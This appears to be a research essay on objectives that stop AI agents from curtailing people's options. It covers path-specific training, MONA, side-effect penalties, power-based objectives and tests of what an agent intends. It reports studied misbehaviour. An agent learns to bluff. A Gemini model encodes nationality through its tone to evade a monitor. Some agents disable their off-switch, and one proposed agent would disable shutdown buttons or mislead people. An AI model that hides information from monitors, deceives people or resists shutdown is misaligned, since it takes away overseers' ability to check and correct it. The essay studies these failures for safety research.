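| Take the long way | Earn 1 and finish | Earn 1 and finish |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earn 10 and finish |
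| Barge | Person falls into the river; earn 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and each action is scored as if the person stayed where they are. Pushing the person would gain the agent nothing, because the short way would still count as blocked, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

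If the person is already in the river, the score is calculated as if they stay there, so the agent takes the short way and earns 10. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random on each step. Occasionally it barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A second tally deducted 11 for barging, to represent what the designers wanted. On this tally, the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent scored 1, and the version with random actions scored 0.9.

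Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty for barging would have been enough in such a simple world. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty. If we gave the agent a fourth action, pulling the person out of the river, the objective would give it no reason to do so, because changes to the person's position earn nothing, whether they help or harm the person.

### Preferences that drift anyway

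The larger experiment uses a simulated recommender system from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system is given a sample of users, picks an article for each and receives a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. By assumption, users also become more interested in the topics they are shown.

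A population of small neural networks learns to make the recommendations, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection creates the unwanted incentive, because a network scores better if its users' tastes have become easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because a system may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then selected networks by the clicks each would have received if users' preferences had followed their natural course.

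The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating the natural course reduced the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The remedy from the earlier work, which moves the networks to new groups of users at every step, looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

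However, preferences drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate system repeatedly shows people the same few topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not the system gains from it. The remaining drift is therefore a side effect of accurate recommendations.

How far this applies to real users depends on whether people come to like what they see. *SimUSER* (2025) found a similar pattern in 50 simulated users played by language models. A recommender showed them only action and horror films, and they tended to rate those genres higher over time, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Their ratings of most other genres tended to fall. These users are models too, so the result makes it somewhat more plausible that people respond the same way but does not establish it.

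### When removing the motive is enough

The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but delicate state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. In their example from computer security, making people type out a full command before they delete their files prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives are best suited to things that are unlikely to be damaged by accident but that a motivated agent could damage.

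It is hard to prove that a state is stable, though one bad accident is enough to show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward mechanism that can be isolated from the agent's work, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. But even political preferences could be unstable. The content that most interests someone might also radicalise them, and a system that isn't trying to change their beliefs would still recommend it.

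The colleagues' options are unstable, because anyone who uses six of the eight slots, whatever their motive, leaves two for everybody else. In such settings, path-specific training can prevent intended reductions but does not change foreseen ones.

Path-specific training can even make a foreseen loss more likely. In an earlier variant of the example, Agent B's colleagues complained about their lack of slots, which lowered its manager's payoff by 2. Suppose the complaints lowered it by 12 instead. An ordinary Agent B would expect 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 from booking the rooms, so it wouldn't book them. An Agent B trained with the colleagues' slots held at eight would leave the complaints out of its calculation, expect 9, and book. The training removes its reason to spare the colleagues, because the complaints also depend on the delicate state.

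The designer could avoid this by cutting only the arrow from the colleagues' slots to their agreement and leaving the arrow to their complaints. The definition of a path-specific objective allows any selection of arrows. But the designer would then be relying on complaints to measure the loss, and an agent could score well by making it harder to complain.

Oberman gives another reason to treat an agent's motive and the size of the loss as separate problems. In his model, an AI adviser earns approval in each round and can either answer as helpfully as possible or give a slightly worse answer that makes the person more reliant on it. In his example, a first reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting for 5 per cent less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and about 0.102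 in one of 16, so the adviser gains overall from building reliance only in the longer session.

Resetting both the adviser's memory and the person's reliance every 15 rounds would therefore remove the motive. But it would not necessarily limit how much control people lose within a session, because they may arrive ready to trust the adviser or come to trust it quickly. Capping the adviser's influence does limit that loss, but the adviser may still have a motive to build reliance if the cap leaves any room for it to grow. Neither measure prevents people's skills from fading without practice, which can happen even if the adviser has no motive to cause it.

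### Removing good influence along with the bad

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives on two small games about deception. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. The player defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak player who retreats is attacked and gets 1 point. An ordinary agent learns to bluff by defending when weak, because it then looks strong, avoids the attack and gets 2 points.

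Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's choice during training. Bluffing no longer benefited the agent, and it learned to retreat when weak. In the second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The first player gains only through the other's bet, and sometimes gains more by misleading them. Removing the arrow took away the agent's reason to inform as well as its reason to deceive. No signal was better than any other, so the agent learned nothing.

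Their alternative, *shielding*, adopts an improved policy only if it passes a check for deception. The check includes a fixed-outcome test of whether the player intended the other player's response. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible setting, which would be impractical in a larger problem. It also relies on the check being right, whereas a path-specific objective can discourage deception without detecting it.

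A developer who uses path-specific objectives should therefore define the delicate state as narrowly as possible. If this is "slots left to colleagues", Agent A can still persuade colleagues by offering a shorter meeting or explaining why the time matters, but it has no reason to persuade them if the delicate state is "colleagues' agreement".

### Training language models one step at a time

Developers rarely have a reliable graph of a language model's surroundings, so they cannot easily choose which arrows to cut. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach that removes the agent's incentive to control anything beyond the current step. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The researchers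 prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

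Agent A's plan also has two steps, reserving the slots and then proposing the manager's time. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the reservation would not depend on whether the colleagues later agreed. It would depend on the overseer's approval when the agent made the reservation, and an overseer who saw no use for six rooms would have no reason to approve. Agent B could justify its reservation with its six interviews. But an overseer who understood Agent A's plan and liked it would teach the agent to carry it out. MONA also cannot prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a single action that both books the rooms and proposes the time.

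The overseer must judge how promising an action looks without using its actual results. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision after each summary, and the result served as the approval. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Similarly, a developer who approved Agent A's reservations by simulating the colleagues' replies would reward it for leaving the colleagues short.

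MONA may also reduce performance somewhat, because an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. It removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that if developers have given a model a character of its own, it may still pursue harmful plans that this training did not encourage.

### Taking care without a stake in the result

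An agent trained to ignore a loss can still know about it. Agent B can predict that its colleagues will have two slots left, but its objective gives it no reason to act on the prediction. Suppose it could host the interviews in a hotel for the same cost as booking the rooms. Both plans would score 9, so whether the colleagues kept their slots would be a matter of chance. Any reason for the agent to protect those slots has to come from outside its objective.

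*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with a predictor and a separate guardrail. The predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards or selects it for what happens when people use its predictions, though it can still predict those consequences if asked. The guardrail uses the predictor's estimates to compare how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. Under an explicit rule that people can inspect, the guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would make the harm too much more likely.

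A booking system could work the same way. One component would plan the interviews under a path-specific objective. Another would forecast how many slots the colleagues would have with and without the plan, and a rule could require the building manager's approval for any plan that left them fewer than four slots. Agent B would then have to ask before booking, even though it meant the colleagues no harm.

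Bengio et al. make a theoretical argument, and their safety proof relies on assumptions about training that would be hard to verify in a real system. They note that many individually acceptable decisions could add up to an unacceptable one. If eight agents each took one slot, each booking might be judged acceptable, yet the human colleagues would have no slots left. The basic rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, but cancelling six interviews would also do harm.

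The developer should also be careful about training the planner against the guardrail. Farquhar, Varma and others warn that an agent trained against a monitor in the ordinary way may learn to evade it. Finally, a guardrail needs a description of the harm it should prevent. The rule about four slots is a judgement about how many options the colleagues ought to keep, and the original reason for calling their options delicate was to avoid such judgements.

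## Training an agent to avoid the loss whatever its role

A developer could make people's options part of the agent's objective, so that every loss of options the agent causes lowers its score, whether the loss is intended as a means or only foreseen as a side effect.

### A price per bit

In the running example, the bookings take 2 bits of individual power from the colleagues. If the developer subtracts a penalty of p for each bit lost, booking yields 9 − 2p for both Agent A and Agent B. Both agents book if p is below 4.5, and neither does if p is above it. No value of p stops Agent A from booking while letting Agent B host its interviews, because the penalty depends only on the size of the loss.

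The penalty can even favour an agent that intends the loss. Agent C, which wants both the interviews and the colleagues' agreement, gets 19 − 2p from booking, so it keeps booking until p reaches 9.5. When p is 6, Agent C still takes the six slots, partly to leave its colleagues short, while Agent B gives up its interviews.

A penalty is more useful when the agent has an alternative that preserves other people's options. In an earlier variant, Agent B could host the interviews in a hotel at a cost of 3, which yields a net 7 and leaves the colleagues all eight slots. Without a penalty, it chooses the meeting rooms, but it switches to the hotel once p exceeds 1. A penalty per bit also protects scarce options more than plentiful ones. Taking the first of eight slots reduces the colleagues' options by 0.19 bits, and taking the sixth reduces them by nearly 0.6.

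### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Researchers first developed such penalties to stop agents from damaging their surroundings in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare how easily the agent can now reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could have reached that state under a baseline. *Relative reachability* is the average decrease across all states, counting any increase as zero. They multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the agent's reward.

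In the main test of the measure, a simulated agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so a simpler penalty for making that position unreachable was the same for both, and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability gave the corner a higher penalty because pushing the box there makes more states unreachable, and the agent learned to take the longer route.

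Krakovna and colleagues also wanted to separate intended effects from side effects. An agent should avoid breaking a vase on its way across a room, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. Their method separates the two only by comparing reward with penalty. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The doctrine of double effect draws a different distinction. If Agent A's manager valued the colleagues' agreement highly enough, the method would permit A's bookings, just as it permits breaking the eggs.

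*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of states to measure side effects. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent extra reward functions that it does not pursue. The method penalizes each action according to how much the action changes the agent's ability to score well on these functions, compared with doing nothing. As few as five randomly generated functions were enough to discourage side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner.

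The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues tested the effect of counting gains in a small world where the agent would soon be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do, so a penalty on decreases alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. Agents trained with relative reachability, or with a version of attainable utility that counted only decreases, disabled the switch. Agents trained with the full version left it working, provided they could plan several steps ahead with an accurate model of the world.

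### Blocking others and undoing the work

Most of the known failures come from the baseline. The table gives the researchers' example of each failure and an office equivalent.

| Baseline | Example | Equivalent in the office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The situation at the start | The agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it | The agent stops colleagues from booking, because each booking leaves fewer free slots than there were that morning |
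| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all | The agent earns its reward when the rooms are confirmed, then cancels them |
| What would have happened without the agent's latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping and has no reason to close it, though the wind may knock over a vase | The agent has no reason to release a room when an interview ends early |

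Researchers call the behaviour in the second row *offsetting*. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline in the third row to prevent it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it. But closing the door is also offsetting, and we want the agent to do that. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline allowed useful offsetting while preventing the harmful kind. They objected to one suggestion, rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, because it would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

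*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) deals with the first row. Its method rewards the agent for remaining able to do tasks it might receive later, and uses a baseline policy to filter out changes the agent did not cause. The paper proves that in a world without chance events, such an agent has no reason to interfere with what would happen anyway. Someone still has to choose the baseline policy, and doing nothing is a poor choice for an agent driving a car.

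The main problem for people's options is that both penalties measure what the *agent* can still do, and a better baseline would not fix this. As long as Agent B can cancel its bookings, it can still reach every possible arrangement of the rooms. Relative reachability without a discount for delay would therefore show no loss, even though the colleagues have only two slots left.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating the agents after training. *RLVP* (2026) instead penalizes an agent during training for breaking rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as a rule against phoning outside business hours. On one benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, and the agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 without the penalty. This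 shows that a penalty need not make an agent passive, though the model was small and rarely completed the tasks. However, the method depends on having rules to enforce, and few offices have a rule about how many slots colleagues should have left.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose in advance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) therefore raise the penalty after each bad outcome and lower it after each good one.

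### Heitzig and Potham's objective

Heitzig and Potham take the idea much further. Their 2026 paper describes an agent that has no task of its own and acts only to keep people's power high over the long term. It does not try to find out what anyone currently wants. It starts from each person's individual power, I, and combines these figures across people into the *present aggregate power*

*P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)*

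where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, a person who can surely attain any one of k goals adds 1/k to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. Giving a second option to someone who has one lowers the sum by 1/2. Giving a ninth to someone who has eight lowers it by only 1/72.

Suppose the manager and one colleague are the only people in the office. The bookings cut the colleague's slots from eight to two, which raises her term from 1/8 to 1/2. To offset this, the manager's term would have to fall by more than 3/8. A manager with three options contributes only 1/3, so no gain could be large enough. A manager with two options would need to end up with more than eight. The calculation is the same whether the manager gains from the colleague's loss itself or from the use of the rooms.

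The protection is strongest for a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for cutting one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds only against gains to one other person. For it to hold against gains to a thousand people, ξ would have to be about 10.

The agent then combines P across time and chance:

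*L = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum, over future moments, of γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ*

Here t is how far away each moment is, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. The parameter η favours steady power over time, and ρ favours certainty. For a single colleague, with ξ and η set to 1 and no discount, a week with 1 bit followed by a week with 3 bits gives a sum of 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. Two weeks with 2 bits each give 0.5, which is better because it is lower. Short periods of severe loss therefore count heavily, even if a period of high power follows.

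Finally, the agent chooses actions with a higher L more often, but does not always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which an agent that fully maximised the measure might destroy.

### Predictions and tests

Heitzig and Potham work out what such an agent would do in several simple models. It would make binding promises about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. It would also check orders that might be mistakes. If people give the wrong order one time in ten and lose little by waiting, it would ask for confirmation once before acting.

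Some other predictions are less welcome. The agent will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. In one example, people have 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent leaves a pause button working only if the chance that people press it at each step is below about one in eleven. Above that, it disables both buttons. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate.

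Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. This defence is weak because the increase is only in power as they measure it, and they expect their measure to leave things out. The measure plausibly undervalues the power to switch an agent off, since people need that power most when the agent's model of the world is wrong.

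The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a planned companion paper. An earlier version of the objective has had one small test, reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). A simulated robot was trained in a grid world where a locked door blocked a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the person's way. This result is encouraging as a test of helpfulness, but with only one person, the experiment could not test the aversion to inequality or show what the robot would do when helping one person harmed another.

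### Leaving decisions to the user

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model assistant to help people write code without taking over their decisions. Their method, Empower, picks a random point in a program that a person has already written and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop.

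Suppose the threshold is one half and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of about 0.73, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.22. The assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer, who probably has a real choice to make there.

In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, an assistant trained with Empower more than doubled the success rate achieved with the best alternative.

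Ellis and colleagues thus show that an empowerment objective can work on a real task with real users. But Empower uses predictability as a stand-in for options, and it considers only the user. A booking agent trained this way might fill in the manager's forms and let the manager make the important decisions, including one that leaves the colleagues with two slots.

### What the agent now intends

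An agent whose score depends on people's options may act for the sake of those options. With a penalty of 6 per bit, for example, Agent B scores −3 if it books and 0 if it doesn't, so it books nothing. If we guaranteed the colleagues all eight slots whatever Agent B did, booking would score 9, so it would book. Under the fixed-outcome test, Agent B therefore booked nothing in order to preserve the colleagues' options.

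This is a good thing to intend, but it restores the agent's incentive to influence the colleagues' options, which path-specific training had removed. The agent now benefits from anything that improves the *measured* options. Suppose Agent A can get the building to open six extra slots at three in the morning. If each slot counts as a separate goal, the colleagues still have eight after the bookings, and the penalty falls to zero. But only two of those are slots that anyone would want, so the colleagues accept the manager's time. An agent could also replace good options with the same number of bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues objected to a penalty on lost empowerment for this reason, because an agent could destroy a vase and replace it with something else without changing the total.

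Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment or individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they are studying how an agent trained on individual power could manipulate its own list of goals. They also derive a way to estimate users' power from logs, based on how often people achieve the goals they pursue and how many goals an interaction typically satisfies. They recommend using this estimate to monitor users' power, not to train agents.

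Even a perfect measure of people's options would not stop an agent from trading one person's options for other people's. Suppose three colleagues have two options each, and one of the first colleague's options is a veto that limits the other two to their present options. Removing the veto leaves her with one option and gives each of the others six. In Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, the sum falls from 1.5 to about 1.33, so the agent prefers to remove the veto. If the veto were certain to lapse anyway, the agent would have no reason to act. It therefore intended her loss, as a means of lowering the sum. The same is true of disabling the destroy button. An objective meant to protect people's options can thus give an agent reasons to intentionally reduce someone's options that it would not have had with an ordinary task.

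### A combined objective

A developer could combine path-specific training with a penalty:

*score of action a = utility if the agent takes a while the colleagues' options follow their natural course − p × the bits they actually lose because of a*

The table compares the scores for booking when p is 2. Booking nothing always scores 0.

| Agent | Penalty only | Path-specific only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
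| A (wants the colleagues to agree) | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| B (has interviews to host) | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| C (wants both) | 15 | 9 | 5 |

With the combined score, Agent A does not book at any price. Agents B and C book for the interviews if p is below 4.5. If the hotel is available for a total of 7, they use it instead, whereas an agent with only path-specific training would still book the meeting rooms for 9.

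Combining the two methods comes closer to the doctrine of double effect than either method alone. Giving no credit for what the loss brings about matches the condition that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the penalty for foreseen losses matches the condition of proportionality. But the combination is only a proposal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method has no penalty for foreseen losses, and Heitzig and Potham's still gives credit for useful ones. The closest published idea is Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that an agent could assist one person on condition that long-term aggregate power does not fall. That condition would treat Agents A and B alike.

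The penalty also restores the agent's incentive to game the measure. The developer could limit this by penalizing each person's loss separately and giving no credit for gains. The agent then could not make up for removing one colleague's veto by giving options to the others. Penalizing only decreases led Turner and colleagues' agents to disable the off-switch, but their penalty measured the agents' own abilities. If the list of people's options includes switching the agent off, disabling the switch counts as a loss and is penalized.

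Some intended reductions are legitimate, which is a harder problem. If someone steals a password, a security agent should lock the thief out, and the thief's loss of access is the means of protecting everyone else. An agent that got no credit for the results of that loss would have no reason to act. The developer would have to leave the thief's access off the list of protected options, or give partial credit for losses used as means, as the secular version of the doctrine might allow.

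Yang and colleagues' grid world would be an easy place to try the combination. If it works, the assistant should stop freezing the bystander even when p is zero, and stand on the bystander's goal less often as p rises.

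## Testing an agent by guaranteeing the outcome

An investigator can turn the fixed-outcome test into an experiment to find out what an agent is aiming at, however it was trained. If Agent A books six slots in order to leave its colleagues with two, it should stop booking once something else already leaves them with two. The investigator does not need to see the agent's plan or know what it values, but must be able to put the agent back in the same situation with one thing changed.

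The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the loss and describe it exactly, such as "colleagues can book only two of the eight slots".
2. Find a way to bring about the same loss that does not depend on the agent.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the agent's instructions and what it can gain.
4. Run the agent repeatedly with and without the change.
5. Compare what it does. If it gives up the action that caused the loss, the loss was at least part of its reason for acting.

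In the office, the building manager could make a standing rule that colleagues may book only the last two slots, while the other six stay open to the manager's agent. Agent A would then stop booking because it has nothing to gain, but Agent B would continue because it still needs the rooms for its interviews.

Suppose the building manager closes six rooms for repairs instead. The colleagues again have two slots, but the closure also takes the six rooms from the manager. Agent B cannot host its interviews, so it stops booking too. An investigator might wrongly conclude that both agents wanted their colleagues to be short of slots.

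It helps to write down in advance what each kind of agent should do under each change. The table includes Agent C, which wants both the interviews and the colleagues' agreement.

| Change | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Books | Books | Books |
| Colleagues may book only two slots | Stops | Books | Books |
| The interviews get free rooms in another building | Books | Stops | Books |
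| Both of these | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Six rooms close for repairs | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A notice about new cleaning hours | Books | Books | Books |

The free rooms show whether Agent B responds to guarantees at all. If it kept booking when its interviews already had rooms, its persistence under the two-slot rule would mean little. The cleaning notice shows whether an agent stops booking whenever anything new appears in its instructions.

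### When behaviour reveals the reason

Ward and colleagues give a *behavioural definition* of intention that matches this procedure. They treat an agent as a rule, Γ, that takes a situation and returns a policy. Let M be the original situation and M′ the same situation with a set of outcomes Y held, in settings W, at the values the original policy would have produced. The agent behaviourally intended an outcome if it belongs to some Y and W for which

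*Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′)*

and no smaller Y or W would change the policy. Utility does not appear in the formula.

They prove that, under two conditions, this agrees with the subjective definition, which uses the agent's own model of the world. The agent must maximise its expected utility after every possible change to its situation. It must also choose the alternative policy when that policy and its original one are equally good.

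The proof starts with what Agent A gets from booking, which doesn't change when the colleagues are held at two slots, because its bookings would have left them with two anyway. So if an optimal agent stops booking, doing nothing must have become at least as good as booking, which is the subjective criterion. Conversely, if doing nothing has become better than booking, an optimal agent will stop. If the two are equally good, optimality alone does not determine what the agent does, so the proof needs the second condition.

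The penalty for booking prevents such a tie in the office. Without it, Agent A would get 10 under the two-slot rule whether or not it booked, and might keep booking out of indifference. An investigator should therefore test an action that carries a penalty for the agent.

The definition also applies to very simple systems. A thermostat that switches off the heating when the sun warms the room behaviourally intends a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is this broad, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

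Language-model agents may not fully meet either condition. Ward and colleagues argued that GPT-4 came close to meeting the first, since it adapts to changes in its prompt across many tasks. But a model can also adapt to things that should make no difference. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The grid had not changed, but the model always switched to its second choice when it had given its first a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. As for the second condition, an unnecessary message or booking often has no consequence that a language model was trained to avoid, so the model may keep acting when it has no reason to.

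Agents can also continue out of habit. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Only the chests earned a reward. When they moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A version of Agent A with a similar habit might keep reserving slots under the two-slot rule, and so appear not to have intended the loss. The investigator would have to retrain such an agent with the rule in place, as in the runs proposed earlier for the bystander experiment.

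Records of an agent's past behaviour cannot usually replace the rerun. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients. A new group of patients also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier data equally well but differ on which treatment is better for the new group. The data show only that the second treatment's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8, so nobody can tell which one the AI will choose. Records are more useful when they already include many cases of the changed condition. An investigator might learn something about Agent A from past weeks in which other people had visibly taken the six slots first.

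### Coins, ambulances and bananas

Ward and colleagues first applied their definition to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues consider the case where the coin is right in front of the agent. The agent still heads for the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there.

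A different agent did intend to get the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. When a coin is placed in front of it, this agent no longer travels to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. On ordinary levels, both kinds of agent run right and finish at the coin, much as Agents A and B leave identical calendars.

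How often an outcome occurs is a poor guide to whether an agent intends it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 per cent of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often the agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, which suggests that the coin had a slight influence on it.

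The CoinRun case is also an imperfect example of the procedure. Putting a coin in front of the agent makes the coin easy to get but does not guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent can jump over it. And Ward and colleagues tested the coin only by itself. They acknowledge that this rules out the coin as a sufficient reason for the agent's policy, but not as one of several joint reasons.

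Ward and colleagues then applied the definition to GPT-4. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Guaranteeing the medical help changed its advice, which the researchers take as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get that help.

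In a word game, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It simply agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 did not stop hinting just because the user had named a fruit.

In another version of the game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user toward "monkey" first, then toward "banana" once the user had said "monkey". By the same reasoning, GPT-4 had intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

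In the remaining example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may already have recognised their purpose, but naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee the user's knowledge. A better experiment would name C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user claims to know how to make it.

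These examples illustrate the definition, but each compares only a few replies from an old model. They are weak evidence of how often a current agent would respond the same way.

### Newer tests on language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, in effect ran a fixed-outcome test, though they do not call it one. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, navigate grids to a goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent needed a key to open it. It picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another set, the researchers removed the door, so the way was open whatever the agent did. It picked up the key in only 17 per cent of those runs. This means the agent had mostly taken the key to get past the door.

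The 17 per cent is harder to interpret. The agent collects the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some of these cases may be accidents. However, 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in these grids were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. An object can therefore attract an agent without being useful to its task, and investigators need to allow for this before treating leftover behaviour as evidence against intention.

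They also tested three changes that should not matter: rotating a grid, reflecting it, and swapping the start and the goal. None had a statistically significant effect on any of their measures. This makes it more likely that the agent responded to the missing door because of what the door did, not just because the grid looked different.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of experiment for any unexpected behaviour. One AI model looks through another model's responses for something odd, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. The system collects 30 responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because two parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers treat the measured effects of the edits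 as correct, but not the written explanations. They also warn that it is often difficult to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause.

An experimenter can also change what a model believes about its situation. In 2026 OpenAI gave a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader and various other authorities preferred, and measured which way its behaviour shifted. During reinforcement learning, the model became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, while its response to the other authorities changed comparatively little. A result for one version of an agent may therefore not apply to the next, so the investigator should repeat the test after further training.

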